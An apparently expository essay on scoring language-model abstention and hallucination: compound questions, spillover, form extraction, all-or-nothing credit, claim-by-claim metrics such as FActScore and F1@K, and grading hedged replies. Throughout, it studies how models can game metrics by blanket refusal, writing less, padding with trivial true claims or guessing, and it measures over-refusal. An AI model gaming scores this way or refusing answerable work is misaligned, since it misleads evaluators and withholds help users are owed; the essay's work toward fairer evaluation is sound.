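The type of field also affects whether a model guesses. In another of Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 received details of a support call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials it picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field let it write that none was available. Any part with fixed options therefore needs a "cannot tell" option.

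### Skipped parts and unreadable replies

A model may also skip a part without saying so. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of copying data from documents into forms, distinguishes fields with a value, fields the model marks as empty, and fields missing from the output. An evaluator can treat a field marked as empty as an abstention, but a missing field may be an oversight.

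In a written reply, a skipped part is more likely to be a mistake. *Compound-QA* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists skipped questions as one of three typical errors when models answer several questions at once. It is safer to record skipped parts as "missing" and give them zero points, even if they are unanswerable, because otherwise a model can earn credit for good judgement by forgetting a question.

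The same applies to replies that a grading program can't read. Somil and colleagues count them as a failure on every field that has a value. Before scoring a reply this way, someone should check whether it is a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected Usman's required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in honestly. A program that expects a form would count these replies as errors rather than whole-task refusals.

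Separate keys also make grading more reliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, finds that model graders often overlook omissions because there is no text to point to. In that paper, only 6.1% of suspected omissions survived a further check, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. With a list of parts, the grader can look for the museum's ticket price and record whether the reply gives one, instead of having to notice the gap unaided.

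### A five-part example

Suppose each task has four answerable parts and one unanswerable part. A right answer or a correct abstention earns 1 point, any wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining on an answerable part scores 0. We can compare three models:

- One refuses everything.
- One answers everything and gets 70% of the answerable parts right.
- A selective model answers three of the answerable parts, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, and abstains on the other two parts.

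Refusing everything earns 1 point out of 5, or 0.20 per part. The model that answers everything averages 4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.6 points on the answerable parts and loses 1 on the unanswerable one, which leaves 0.6 points, or 0.12 per part. The selective model averages 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 1 = 3.4 points, or 0.68 per part.

| Score per part | Credit for correct abstentions | The same, with a refusal penalty of 0.5 | No points for any abstention |
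|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Selective | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Without a refusal penalty, a model that answers everything has to get more than 75% of the answerable parts right to beat one that abstains on everything. A refusal penalty of 0.5 reverses their ranking, but it also lowers the confidence threshold for answering a clearly answerable part to 25%. Giving no points for any abstention produces the same ranking without lowering the threshold.

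### Compound tasks don't defeat blanket refusal

If a compound task has four answerable parts and one unanswerable part, a model that refuses the whole task gets credit only for the unanswerable part. This discourages blanket refusal but may not eliminate it.

Grouping questions into multi-part tasks doesn't change the score of a model that always refuses, as long as the designer adds up the points. In 100 tasks like the one above, such a model earns 100 points on 500 parts, and it earns the same 100 points if the designer asks the 500 questions one at a time. Its score is low because 80% of the questions are answerable, and a designer can choose that proportion without grouping the questions.

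A stricter rule could deny credit for a refusal that doesn't say which part is unanswerable, but a model could get round it by writing "I can't tell" five times.

Grouping questions in one prompt can cause spillover, in which one part affects the model's response to another. The model may decline to answer parts it would otherwise have answered because one part is unanswerable. Or it may invent an answer to the unanswerable part because it has answered all the others. A test with one question per prompt can't detect either effect.

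### Measuring spillover

To measure spillover, the designer also has to ask each part alone in a new conversation, with the same supporting text and permission to abstain. The designer can then compare the model's coverage when the parts are asked alone and together.

Comparing only these two conditions isn't quite enough, since a model may answer fewer parts simply because the prompt contains more of them. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models had to list a patient's current medicines from health records, a task with no unanswerable part. In all 20 combinations of model and data format, they tended to leave out real medicines at least as often as they added false ones, and smaller models stopped improving at around 7 to 10 medicines.

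A third condition separates the two effects. The designer restores the missing sentence, so that the same five parts are all answerable, and asks them together. The results might look like this:

| | Coverage of the four answerable parts | Abstention on the unanswerable part |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 90% | 80% |
| Five parts together, all answerable | 86% | – |
| Five parts together, one unanswerable | 70% | 55% |

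In this invented example, coverage falls by 20 points when the parts appear together. Asking five things at once accounts for 4 of those points, and the unanswerable part accounts for the other 16. The model also makes up an answer to the unanswerable part in 45% of cases instead of 20%. It may be refusing some tasks entirely and answering every part of others, so the designer should also check how the abstentions are distributed. One hundred abstentions could come from 20 five-part tasks refused in full, or from 100 tasks with one abstention each.

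Coverage doesn't show whether the answers got worse. A model could answer just as many parts but make more mistakes, so the share of its answers that are wrong needs the same comparison.

In 2024, Hou and colleagues compared asking questions together with asking them separately. They used GPT-4o to write 1,500 compound questions, each with a reference answer, and asked another model to judge whether a response was at least as good as the reference. The two models they studied in both conditions, Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM 2.5 7B, did substantially worse when the questions came together, perhaps partly because their answers were much shorter. Every part had an answer, so the study provides no evidence about abstention. The separate questions were also asked one after another in the same conversation, so earlier questions could still affect later ones.

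A part's position can also affect how well a model answers it. Hou and colleagues took sets of three mostly unrelated questions and moved each one to the beginning, middle and end. Averaged over the three questions, InternLM matched or beat the reference 50% of the time at the beginning, 45% in the middle and 50% at the end. Llama's figures were 41%, 40% and 40%. The test set has only 100 questions of this type, so Llama's one-point difference could easily be chance. These models are small and old, and current ones may not have the same weakness.

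A designer can easily control for position by making five versions of each task and moving every part along by one place each time, so that each part appears once in every position. If the unanswerable part always came last, the designer could not separate spillover from the effect of position.

### Forms with missing fields

No established benchmark appears to mix answerable and unanswerable questions in one prompt, score them separately and compare the scores with those for the same questions asked alone. The closest existing tests involve forms and data extraction, where some fields have no value in the source document.

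Not all extraction tests can be used to score abstention. Each of the 995 samples in *LLMStructBench* (2026) pairs a form with messages that contain all the required information, so leaving a field empty is never correct.

In *RxScribe Bench*, two annotators labelled each field of a prescription as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. Somil and colleagues report three rates separately: the share of hard-to-read fields that the model attempts, the share of clear fields that it attempts, and the share of absent fields that it leaves blank. The first two rates together distinguish a selective model, which attempts few hard fields but nearly all the clear ones, from an unresponsive model, which attempts few of either.

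They count a blank in a hard field as a miss, because a human annotator could read the entry. That shows that the information is on the page, but a model may still be right not to trust its own reading. Their main correctness score also makes guessing attractive. It works out as

2 × credit earned / (fields filled in + fields with a value on the page)

This score has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, and it can reward guessing in the same way. A model that scores 0.80 gains by writing down a reading it is only 45% sure of.

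Somil and colleagues count fabrications in three groups, based on how much harm they could do. Invented medicines are the most serious, followed by invented clinical values such as lab results, and then invented details about the clinic. A designer who prefers a single score can reflect the same ranking by giving each part its own error penalty, perhaps 9 for the medicine and 1 for the clinic's details.

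Other tests treat empty fields differently. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) reports that most models correctly identified at least 85% of the empty fields in handwritten forms, and that the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 93%. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) uses a "factual rate", the share of fields filled in by the model that also have a value in the human-made reference data, and a "completeness rate", the share of fields with a value in the reference data that the model also fills in. A wrong value doesn't lower either rate if the field should contain something, so the paper measures accuracy separately.

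*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for correctly marking a field as empty, and it treats a missing field as if the model had marked it empty. (It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues.) For fields that hold a single value, a model that returned nothing would therefore score the share of fields that are blank. Of the 16,534 entries that people checked in the benchmark's forms, about 84% have a marked location on the page and most of the rest are blank fields, so returning nothing would probably score no more than about 16% on these forms.

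The table applies the always-refuse test to these measures.

| Measure | Score for leaving every field blank |
|---|---|
| Somil and colleagues: correctness | 0 |
| Somil and colleagues: absent fields left blank | 100% |
| Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues: accuracy on single-value fields | The share of blank fields |
| *From Handwriting to Structured Data*: empty fields identified | 100% |
| *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*: completeness | 0 |

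Reporting that a model identified, for example, 93% of empty fields is useful only alongside the share of other fields that the model filled in.

These tests don't measure spillover, because they don't ask for each field alone. An evaluator could compare a form that has a missing value with an otherwise identical form that has the value restored. This would be fairer than comparing prescriptions that have many absent fields with prescriptions that have few, because the two groups probably also differ in handwriting and length.

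### Parts that depend on each other

One missing fact can make several parts of a task unanswerable. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, includes a task to calculate the mean total score and the proportions of high and low performers from a spreadsheet of staff evaluations. The test removes the column of total scores and keeps four partial scores, but gives no rule for combining them, so none of the three figures can be calculated.

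If these were scored as three separate parts, a model that noticed the missing column would earn 3 points for correct abstentions, and one that guessed how to rebuild it would probably lose 3, so the benchmark would count one decision three times. The designer can score the three figures as one part or ask for figures that depend on different columns.

Chains of questions cause a similar problem. Suppose a model must say who designed a museum, where that architect was born and how many people live in that town. If nobody knows the architect's birthplace, the population question is unanswerable too. Benchmark developers should label both questions as unanswerable but leave the population question unscored. Alternatively, they can name a town in the third question so that it no longer depends on the second.

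*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how models handle such chains. It has 889 unanswerable questions of two to five steps each. Each one links a question that has a false premise, an unknown answer or missing context to valid steps based on Wikipedia pages. The flaw can be at the start, middle or end of the chain. The models could make up to eight searches, and a refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason.

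The best of the ten models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, correctly refused 42.9% of the questions. All ten did best when the flaw came at the end.

| | Flaw at the start | Flaw in the middle | Flaw at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: correct refusals | 17% | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4: made-up answers | 81% | 91% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: correct refusals | 30% | 31% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: made-up answers | 66% | 61% | 38% |

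This is the best available evidence that a model may invent a fact to complete the rest of a task. False premises, the easiest kind of flaw for every model, make up 59% of the questions in both the middle and end groups, so they don't explain the difference. The length of the chains might explain some of it, because a question with a flaw in the middle needs at least three steps, while one with a flaw at the end can have two. The evidence is also indirect, because these models had to give one final answer, whereas a model given five unrelated requests can leave one blank and still complete the others.

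Xie and colleagues give each question a single outcome. A version with separately scored steps could credit models for the valid steps they work out before the flaw. It would also include answerable parts, so it could measure over-refusal, which the current benchmark can't.

Their results also show why running out of time or searches needs its own scoring category. Qwen3.6-27B gave made-up answers to only 26% of the questions, the lowest rate of the ten models. But it used up its searches without giving a final response on 55%, and refused correctly on 16%. GPT-5.4 made up answers to 73% and refused correctly on 25%. A benchmark that counted every missing response as an abstention would make Qwen3.6-27B look much more careful than it was.

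### All-or-nothing credit

Some benchmarks give credit for a task only if every part is right. The grading instructions for *ATLAS* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning, count a multi-part answer as incorrect if any part is wrong. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes a five-part task only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

A model that refuses everything fails under this rule because it never gets the answerable parts right. But the rule also favors any guess over "I don't know" on those parts, as benchmarks that count only right answers do. Suppose the selective model from the five-part example has only a 20% chance of answering the fourth answerable part correctly. It can't pass the task if it abstains on that part, but if it guesses, it passes 0.9³ × 0.2 = 15% of tasks. When the points for each part are added up instead, the same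 guess lowers the model's score from 0.68 to 0.56 per part.

All-or-nothing credit makes more sense when the parts form one product. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, uses it in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a model produces a piece of legal work from a client's documents. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task with 57 grading criteria, about a $458 million acquisition. A model that passed each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 57 only 5% of the time. To pass all 57 half the time, it would need to pass each one 98.8% of the time.

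The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, with 120 private tasks. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives results for 28 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 93.6% of the criteria but only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen models passed no tasks, so they tie at zero on the main score. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of criteria passed, as does Vals AI, which runs the benchmark separately.

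### Voiding a task for one hallucination

In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three other models check the work against the grading criteria. The leaderboard includes models released up to November 2026.

| | Tasks passed, with the hallucination check | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
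|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |

Of the top 15 models on the leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 passed the most criteria but ranked tenth. If its hallucinations were spread randomly across the tasks, only about 19% of its work would be free of them. The lower ranking seems reasonable for legal work, since a lawyer who finds an invented clause in a memo has to recheck everything else.

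But the check doesn't make it worthwhile to abstain on a required point. Unless the criteria accept "the documents don't say", leaving the point out always fails the task, while a guess has some chance of passing. The check mainly discourages unsupported statements that the model didn't need to make.

A designer can also void tasks while still giving credit for individual parts. Suppose any wrong answer reduces a five-part task to zero, but otherwise the model keeps its points. The three models from the five-part example would then score:

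- Refuses everything: 0.20 per part
- Answers everything: 0, because it always gets the unanswerable part wrong
- Selective: 0.73 × 4 / 5 = 0.58, since it makes no mistakes in 73% of tasks

Voiding works like an error penalty that grows during the task. If a model has S points from the other parts, it keeps them by abstaining and gets S + 1 with probability p by answering. It should therefore answer only if

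p > S / (S + 1)

If a correct part adds 1 point and a wrong one forfeits all the points earned so far, answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence with 1 point at stake and above 80% with 4. After a mistake, further wrong answers lose no points. If the parts are separate questions and the user can benefit from each answer independently, a fixed penalty for each wrong part is fairer and easier to explain. The designer can still publish the share of tasks without any errors.

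### How much evidence the parts provide

Five parts in one task provide less evidence than five separate tasks, because the parts' results tend to be correlated. A model that misreads the museum text may get several parts wrong, and one that refuses the prompt abstains on all of them.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of parts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective number of independent questions is the total number of parts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of parts per task and ρ is the correlation between parts of the same task. With five parts per task and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 500 parts provide about as much information as 227 independent questions. If a model gets 70% of the parts right, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 500 independent questions.

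Writing more tasks therefore helps more than making each task longer. At the same correlation, lengthening each of the 100 tasks from five parts to ten raises the equivalent number of independent questions from 227 to only 270, while writing another 100 five-part tasks raises it to about 455. A designer can get a margin of error that accounts for the correlation, without knowing it in advance, by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the results and recalculating the score.

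Ferguson and colleagues report an extreme case. Their financial form has 369 fields, and none of the six models they tested produced a valid form for any of the seven documents. Each model therefore has 2,583 failed fields but only seven separate outcomes, and each failure reflects the model's ability to write a very long form more than its ability to read the document.

Long tasks can also dominate the average. Those seven documents contain 84% of the benchmark's fields. Gemini 3 Flash got 6.9% of all fields right, but the average of its scores on the 35 documents is 39%. The two averages are equal if every task has the same number of parts. Otherwise the designer has to decide whether each part or each task should count equally, and state which.

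## Scoring long answers claim by claim

Unlike a compound task, a request for a biography or a report usually doesn't list the parts of the answer. The model decides how many claims to make, so it can avoid errors by writing less. A fair score has to account for both the errors in the text and how much the text leaves out.

### Splitting and checking

Many current tests build on a procedure by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and scored each biography in three steps:

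1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Check each fact against Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" makes three claims. She was born in Warsaw and won the physics prize, but in 1903, so the sentence scores two out of three. Grading the sentence as a whole would miss that it is partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

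Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also had language models check the claims. With the best checker for each system, the overall score was within two percentage points of the human score. This was partly because wrong verdicts in both directions cancelled out, so it doesn't mean the individual verdicts were that reliable.

The designer also has to decide how to score claims that the sources neither confirm nor contradict. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people check 320 claims from model responses against Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. The models' accuracy is 55% if the inconclusive claims count as unsupported and 95% if they are left out.

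Song and colleagues count open claims as unsupported, while Becker and colleagues leave them out. Leaving them out favours a model that invents details too obscure to check, but counting them as unsupported penalises true claims when the search fails. For the long-answer task in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues compared their automatic checks of 500 claims with human checks. The search had failed to find the relevant Wikipedia passage for 15.4% of the claims, and the final automatic verdicts matched the human ones for 76.8%. A designer who counts open claims as unsupported should therefore have people check a sample of them.

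### Why precision rewards saying little

Precision is the share of claims that a source supports. A biography with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, while one with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, although the reader learns far more from it.

Min and colleagues' results show two ways a model can raise its average precision by writing less. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so a model can raise its average by refusing to write biographies of obscure people. Precision also fell towards the end of the biographies, so stopping early helps too.

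FActScore penalizes neither refusals nor answers with few claims, because it leaves refused prompts out of the average and doesn't depend on the number of claims. Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B, two small models from 2023, both had a precision of about 40%, but Vicuna made 46 claims per biography and Alpaca made 17. Vicuna therefore gave about 18 supported facts per biography and Alpaca about 7, though Vicuna also made about 17 more unsupported claims. Min and colleagues, who proposed the score, acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

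How refusals are scored can matter even more than length. Becker and colleagues use a version of FActScore that counts every refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. They asked two versions of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, for biographies of 500 people. One version had standard training, and the other was trained with their method, Recall Rewrite, which removes from the training examples any claims the model didn't already know.

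| | Standard training | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (calculated) | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Average precision if refusals count as 100% | 34% | 76% |
| Average precision without refusals (calculated) | 34% | 52% |
| Average precision if refusals count as 0% (calculated) | 33% | 26% |

Recall Rewrite leads by 42 points under the published rule and by about 19 if refusals are left out, but trails by 7 if refusals score zero. Becker and colleagues warn that its higher score reflects a more cautious policy and shouldn't be read as better factual writing at equal coverage.

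Claim counts are easier to interpret. The method produced about 2,500 fewer supported claims and about 7,000 fewer unsupported ones, which is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as a supported one does good. The biographies each model wrote averaged about ten supported claims, but the average number of unsupported claims fell from 18 with the standard model to 8 with the method. Some of this drop comes from which people were left out, since almost all the refusals were about people on whom the standard model hallucinated.

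The same counts lead to a different conclusion on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Becker and colleagues also tested a simpler method there, UNITcut, which removes training claims to which the model assigns low probability. It never refused, and it produced more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than standard training, so it was better however one weighs the two. Recall Rewrite had a higher FActScore than UNITcut (84.1 against 79.4), but it produced about 1,950 fewer supported claims and about 720 fewer unsupported ones. It is therefore the better method only if an unsupported claim does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a supported one does good.

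### Adding recall with F1@K

LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts on 38 topics, came with a score that also rewards saying enough. Song and colleagues adopted this score, F1@K. The designer chooses K, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. If an answer has S supported claims and U unsupported ones, then:

- Precision P = S / (S + U)
- Recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
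- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 64, an answer with 16 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 48 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones has a lower precision, 0.80, but scores higher, at 0.77, because its recall is 0.75.

Up to K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + U + K)

This has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, with K in place of the number of questions, so an extra claim again raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the answer that scores 0.77, the threshold is 39%. Adding ten claims, four right and six wrong, raises its score from 0.774 to 0.776.

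Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, so adding another claim raises the score only if that claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer. If K is 64 and an answer has 63 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones, a model gains from adding any claim that is more than 44% likely to be right. With one more supported claim, the threshold rises to about 80%.

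Like the F-score, F1@K gives zero both to a refusal and to a biography in which every claim is false. A designer who wants to separate them can apply the error penalty L to claims:

(S − L × U) / K, where S counts no more than K supported claims

A refusal then scores 0 and a completely false biography scores below 0. The confidence threshold stays at L / (1 + L) until the answer has K supported claims, after which more claims can only lower the score. With K = 64 and L = 1, the short answer above scores 0.25 and the long one scores 0.56. Raising L to 3 lowers the long answer's score to 0.19, so the short answer, still at 0.25, scores higher. F1@K has no parameter for how much harm an error does.

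### Choosing K

K decides how long a good answer should be, and it can change which answer wins.

| K | 16 supported, 0 unsupported | 48 supported, 12 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 178 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The short answer scores higher only if K is below 20. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64. A single answer with those figures would have about 39 supported claims.

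Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses to the same kind of prompt. This keeps K realistic, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. An answer with 20 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 1.00 if the median is 20, but 0.67 if adding several models that give longer answers raises the median to 40. A benchmark that adds models over time should therefore fix K at the start.

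A single K also penalizes answers about obscure subjects. If the source contains only 15 facts about a person, even a perfect biography scores no more than 0.38 with K = 64, and the model can raise its score only by adding claims the source doesn't support. The designer can set K for each prompt based on how much the source contains.

The prompt should ask for about as many facts as K requires. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more accurate long answers, uses K = 100 and adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, so a model that writes three careful paragraphs has ignored an instruction. Without that request, the same three paragraphs might be just what a user wants, and K = 100 would lower their score for being short. As with an open rubric, the designer can tell the model how many facts to aim for and how much an unsupported one lowers the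 score.

### What happens when precision and recall appear together

LongWiki, the long-answer task in HalluLens, has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe a cyclone's effects on Réunion. Like the benchmark's short questions, the prompts come from Wikipedia pages, but not the most obscure ones. Bang and colleagues use K = 32, check claims only against Wikipedia, and leave refusals out of these scores.

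The last column of the table shows what F1@32 would be if each refusal counted as zero.

| | Refused | Precision | Recall | F1@32 | F1@32 with refusals as zero (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% | 62.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7% | 52.4% | 75.5% | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.7% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5 | 53.5 |
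| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.9% | 57.0% | 65.0% | 58.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 45.4% | 64.0% | 51.0 | 39.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B is ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the published score but behind it if refusals count as zero. Readers can calculate this only because Bang and colleagues publish the refusal rate.

The two Claude models have the same combined score (F1@32), even though Sonnet, judging from the averages, gave about two more supported claims per answer than Haiku and five or six more unsupported ones. Most users who care about hallucinations would probably prefer Haiku's answers.

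These models are from 2024. More recently, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used F1@K to compare refusing whole answers with leaving out doubtful claims. In the paper's own method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes the answer mainly from the reliable steps. The table shows average scores on five sets of long-answer prompts.

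| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained to refuse when unsure | 37.9 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Trained to leave out doubtful claims | 63.2 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Qwen3-14B's answers also became 61% shorter. A shorter answer can therefore score better on F1@K if most of the claims it drops are wrong and K isn't too high.

Refusing scored poorly partly because of the formula. A refused prompt scores zero, so replacing a mostly false answer with a refusal lowers the average if the answer contained even one supported claim. With an error penalty of 1, refusing would raise the score whenever more than half of the claims were false. The comparison is good evidence that leaving out individual claims keeps more useful content than refusing outright, but weak evidence of how well the models chose what to refuse.

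### Padding with true but trivial claims

A model can also reach K by adding true claims that nobody needs. If the answer with 16 supported claims adds 32 truisms, such as that Paris is a city, its F1@64 rises from 0.40 to 0.86. An error penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to false claims.

The program that splits a response into claims can itself add padding. SAFE, the checker released with LongFact, extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. It also split a remark about one museum into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Sixteen remarks like this would be enough to reach a K of 64.

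Song and colleagues instead extract only checkable statements about events or states, and keep details of time and place attached. Three people compared the claims that this method and SAFE extracted from the same texts, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Their method removes many duplicates, but it still keeps useless facts that are true and checkable. A designer can also merge overlapping claims before counting and exclude facts that the prompt already contains. The designer then has to set K using the same splitting method, since a finer split makes every answer look more complete.

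### A list of required facts

All these scores weight every claim equally, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore. Min and colleagues show where this fails with a short biography of Mary I of England. The biography has high precision and explains that she lost her place in the line of succession because her father's marriage was annulled, but it never explains how she regained her place and became queen. Ten more facts about her childhood would raise its F1@K without supplying that explanation.

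The alternative is to list in advance the facts an answer must cover. For Mary I, the list might contain her parents, her removal from the succession and later return to it, the year she became queen, her marriage, her religious policy and her death. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the answer states correctly, so adding trivia doesn't raise it. The designer still needs to split the rest of the text into claims and check them, since an answer can cover the whole list and also include invented facts.

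Such a list restores some of the advantages of a compound task, because each fact has its own answer key. But it takes more work than choosing K, and two historians might disagree about what belongs on it. An answer that leaves out a listed fact but includes an equally important unlisted one loses credit. The designer can reduce this problem by keeping the list short and having several people write lists independently, then using only the facts that most of them chose.

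### Leaving a fact out and admitting that it is missing

An answer can omit a fact without comment, or it can state that the model couldn't establish it. If a biography doesn't mention when someone died, a reader may conclude that the person is still alive, but a reader who sees that the model couldn't find a date of death knows to look elsewhere.

Claim-based scores give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know something, and the admission may even lower its score. One system in Min and colleagues' study wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented". The annotators marked this as unsupported, which lowered the system's precision. Their decision is defensible, because the sentence is a claim about the historical record, and Arbore has a Wikipedia page. "I could not establish when he was born" is different, since it describes only what the model knows. The program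 that splits answers into claims should leave such statements out of the encyclopedia check.

With a list of required facts, a designer can then give admissions a score of their own:

- Right: 1 point
- "I could not establish this": 0 points
- Left out without comment: −0.25 points
- Wrong: −1 point

Suppose the prompt names ten facts to cover and asks the model to mention any it can't establish. Three answers each get six facts right and differ only in how they handle the other four.

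| The other four facts | Precision | F1@10 | Score with the points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out without comment | 100% | 0.75 | 5 |
| "I could not establish this" for each | 100%, or 60% if the admissions count as unsupported claims | 0.75, or 0.60 | 6 |
| Guessed, with one right | 70% | 0.70 | 4 |

Under precision and F1@10, the honest answer scores no better than the silent one, and it ranks last if the program that splits answers into claims is careless. It ranks first under the score in the last column. That score gives no credit for the admission itself, so a model that refuses the whole task still scores 0, and the confidence threshold for stating a fact stays at 50%. Giving positive credit for each admission would raise both the refusing model's score and the threshold.

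An admission of not knowing should count only for the fact it names. Otherwise a model could avoid every deduction for omissions by ending each biography with "I could not establish anything else." These deductions are fair only if the prompt names the required facts, because biographies aren't expected to list everything they leave out, and the model has no other way to identify which omissions will be penalized.

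## Grading: telling abstentions, hedges and wrong answers apart

All the scores so far work only if a grader can sort replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "1912" and "I don't know" are easy to sort. "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1912" is harder, and a model that often hedges like this can gain or lose many points depending on the grader's rules.

### Whether there is an answer, then whether it is right

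A grader can be a person or a language model. Either can take each reply through three steps:

1. Check that the reply is complete. If it isn't, record what went wrong and stop.
2. Decide whether the reply answers the question, without looking at the answer key.
3. If it does, compare the answer with the key. If the key is "should abstain", any answer is wrong.

Hiding the answer key in the second step prevents hindsight bias. A grader who knows that the answer is 1912 may treat "maybe 1912" as an answer and "maybe 1913" as an admission of ignorance, although both replies are equally hedged.

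AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) also separates the two decisions, using one prompt to detect abstentions and another to check answers. But the abstention prompt includes the reference answers and a label for whether the tested model should abstain. Although the prompt includes a warning that these can be noisy, a "should abstain" label could still bias the grader towards counting a vague reply as an abstention.

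### Hard cases

Suppose the question is "In which year did the Titanic sink?" and the key is 1912.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Probably 1912." | Right |
| "Probably 1913." | Wrong |
| "1912, but please check this." | Right |
| "1912 or 1913." | Wrong |
| "I don't know. It may have been 1912." | Abstention |
| "I can't tell without access to a reference book." | Abstention |
| "Do you mean the ship or the film?" | Abstention (here an over-refusal) |
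| "The Titanic never sank." | Wrong |
| "The Titanic sank in" | Incomplete |

Adding "probably" or "please check this" doesn't change the grade, because the model has still chosen one year. Kirichenko and colleagues use a more lenient abstention prompt, under which a reply with enough caveats can count as an abstention. For facts that change over time, an approximate answer also counts if it comes with a disclaimer about the model's training cut-off.

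Existing benchmarks disagree about how to grade replies that name two possible answers. Wei and colleagues ask which Dutch player scored in a 2022 World Cup match. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and they count "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as wrong, even if the model adds that it isn't sure about van Dijk. Jackson and colleagues give their grader the example of a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, and they count the reply as not attempted because the model says it doesn't know. With an error penalty of 1, the two grades differ by a full point.

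Ambiguous questions need an exception. If a user asks for the population of Springfield without naming a state, a reply that gives figures for two Springfields is helpful. Kirichenko and colleagues count such a reply, or a request for clarification, as an appropriate abstention. The answer key should mark which questions are ambiguous, so that a model can't use the exception to list several answers to a clear question.

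An abstention may explain what is missing, as in "The text doesn't name the director." The grader should read the whole reply. When Jung and Gonen asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this wasn't a widely known incident, then described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train in Los Angeles. The opening is close to an abstention, but a user could easily take the description that follows as the answer.

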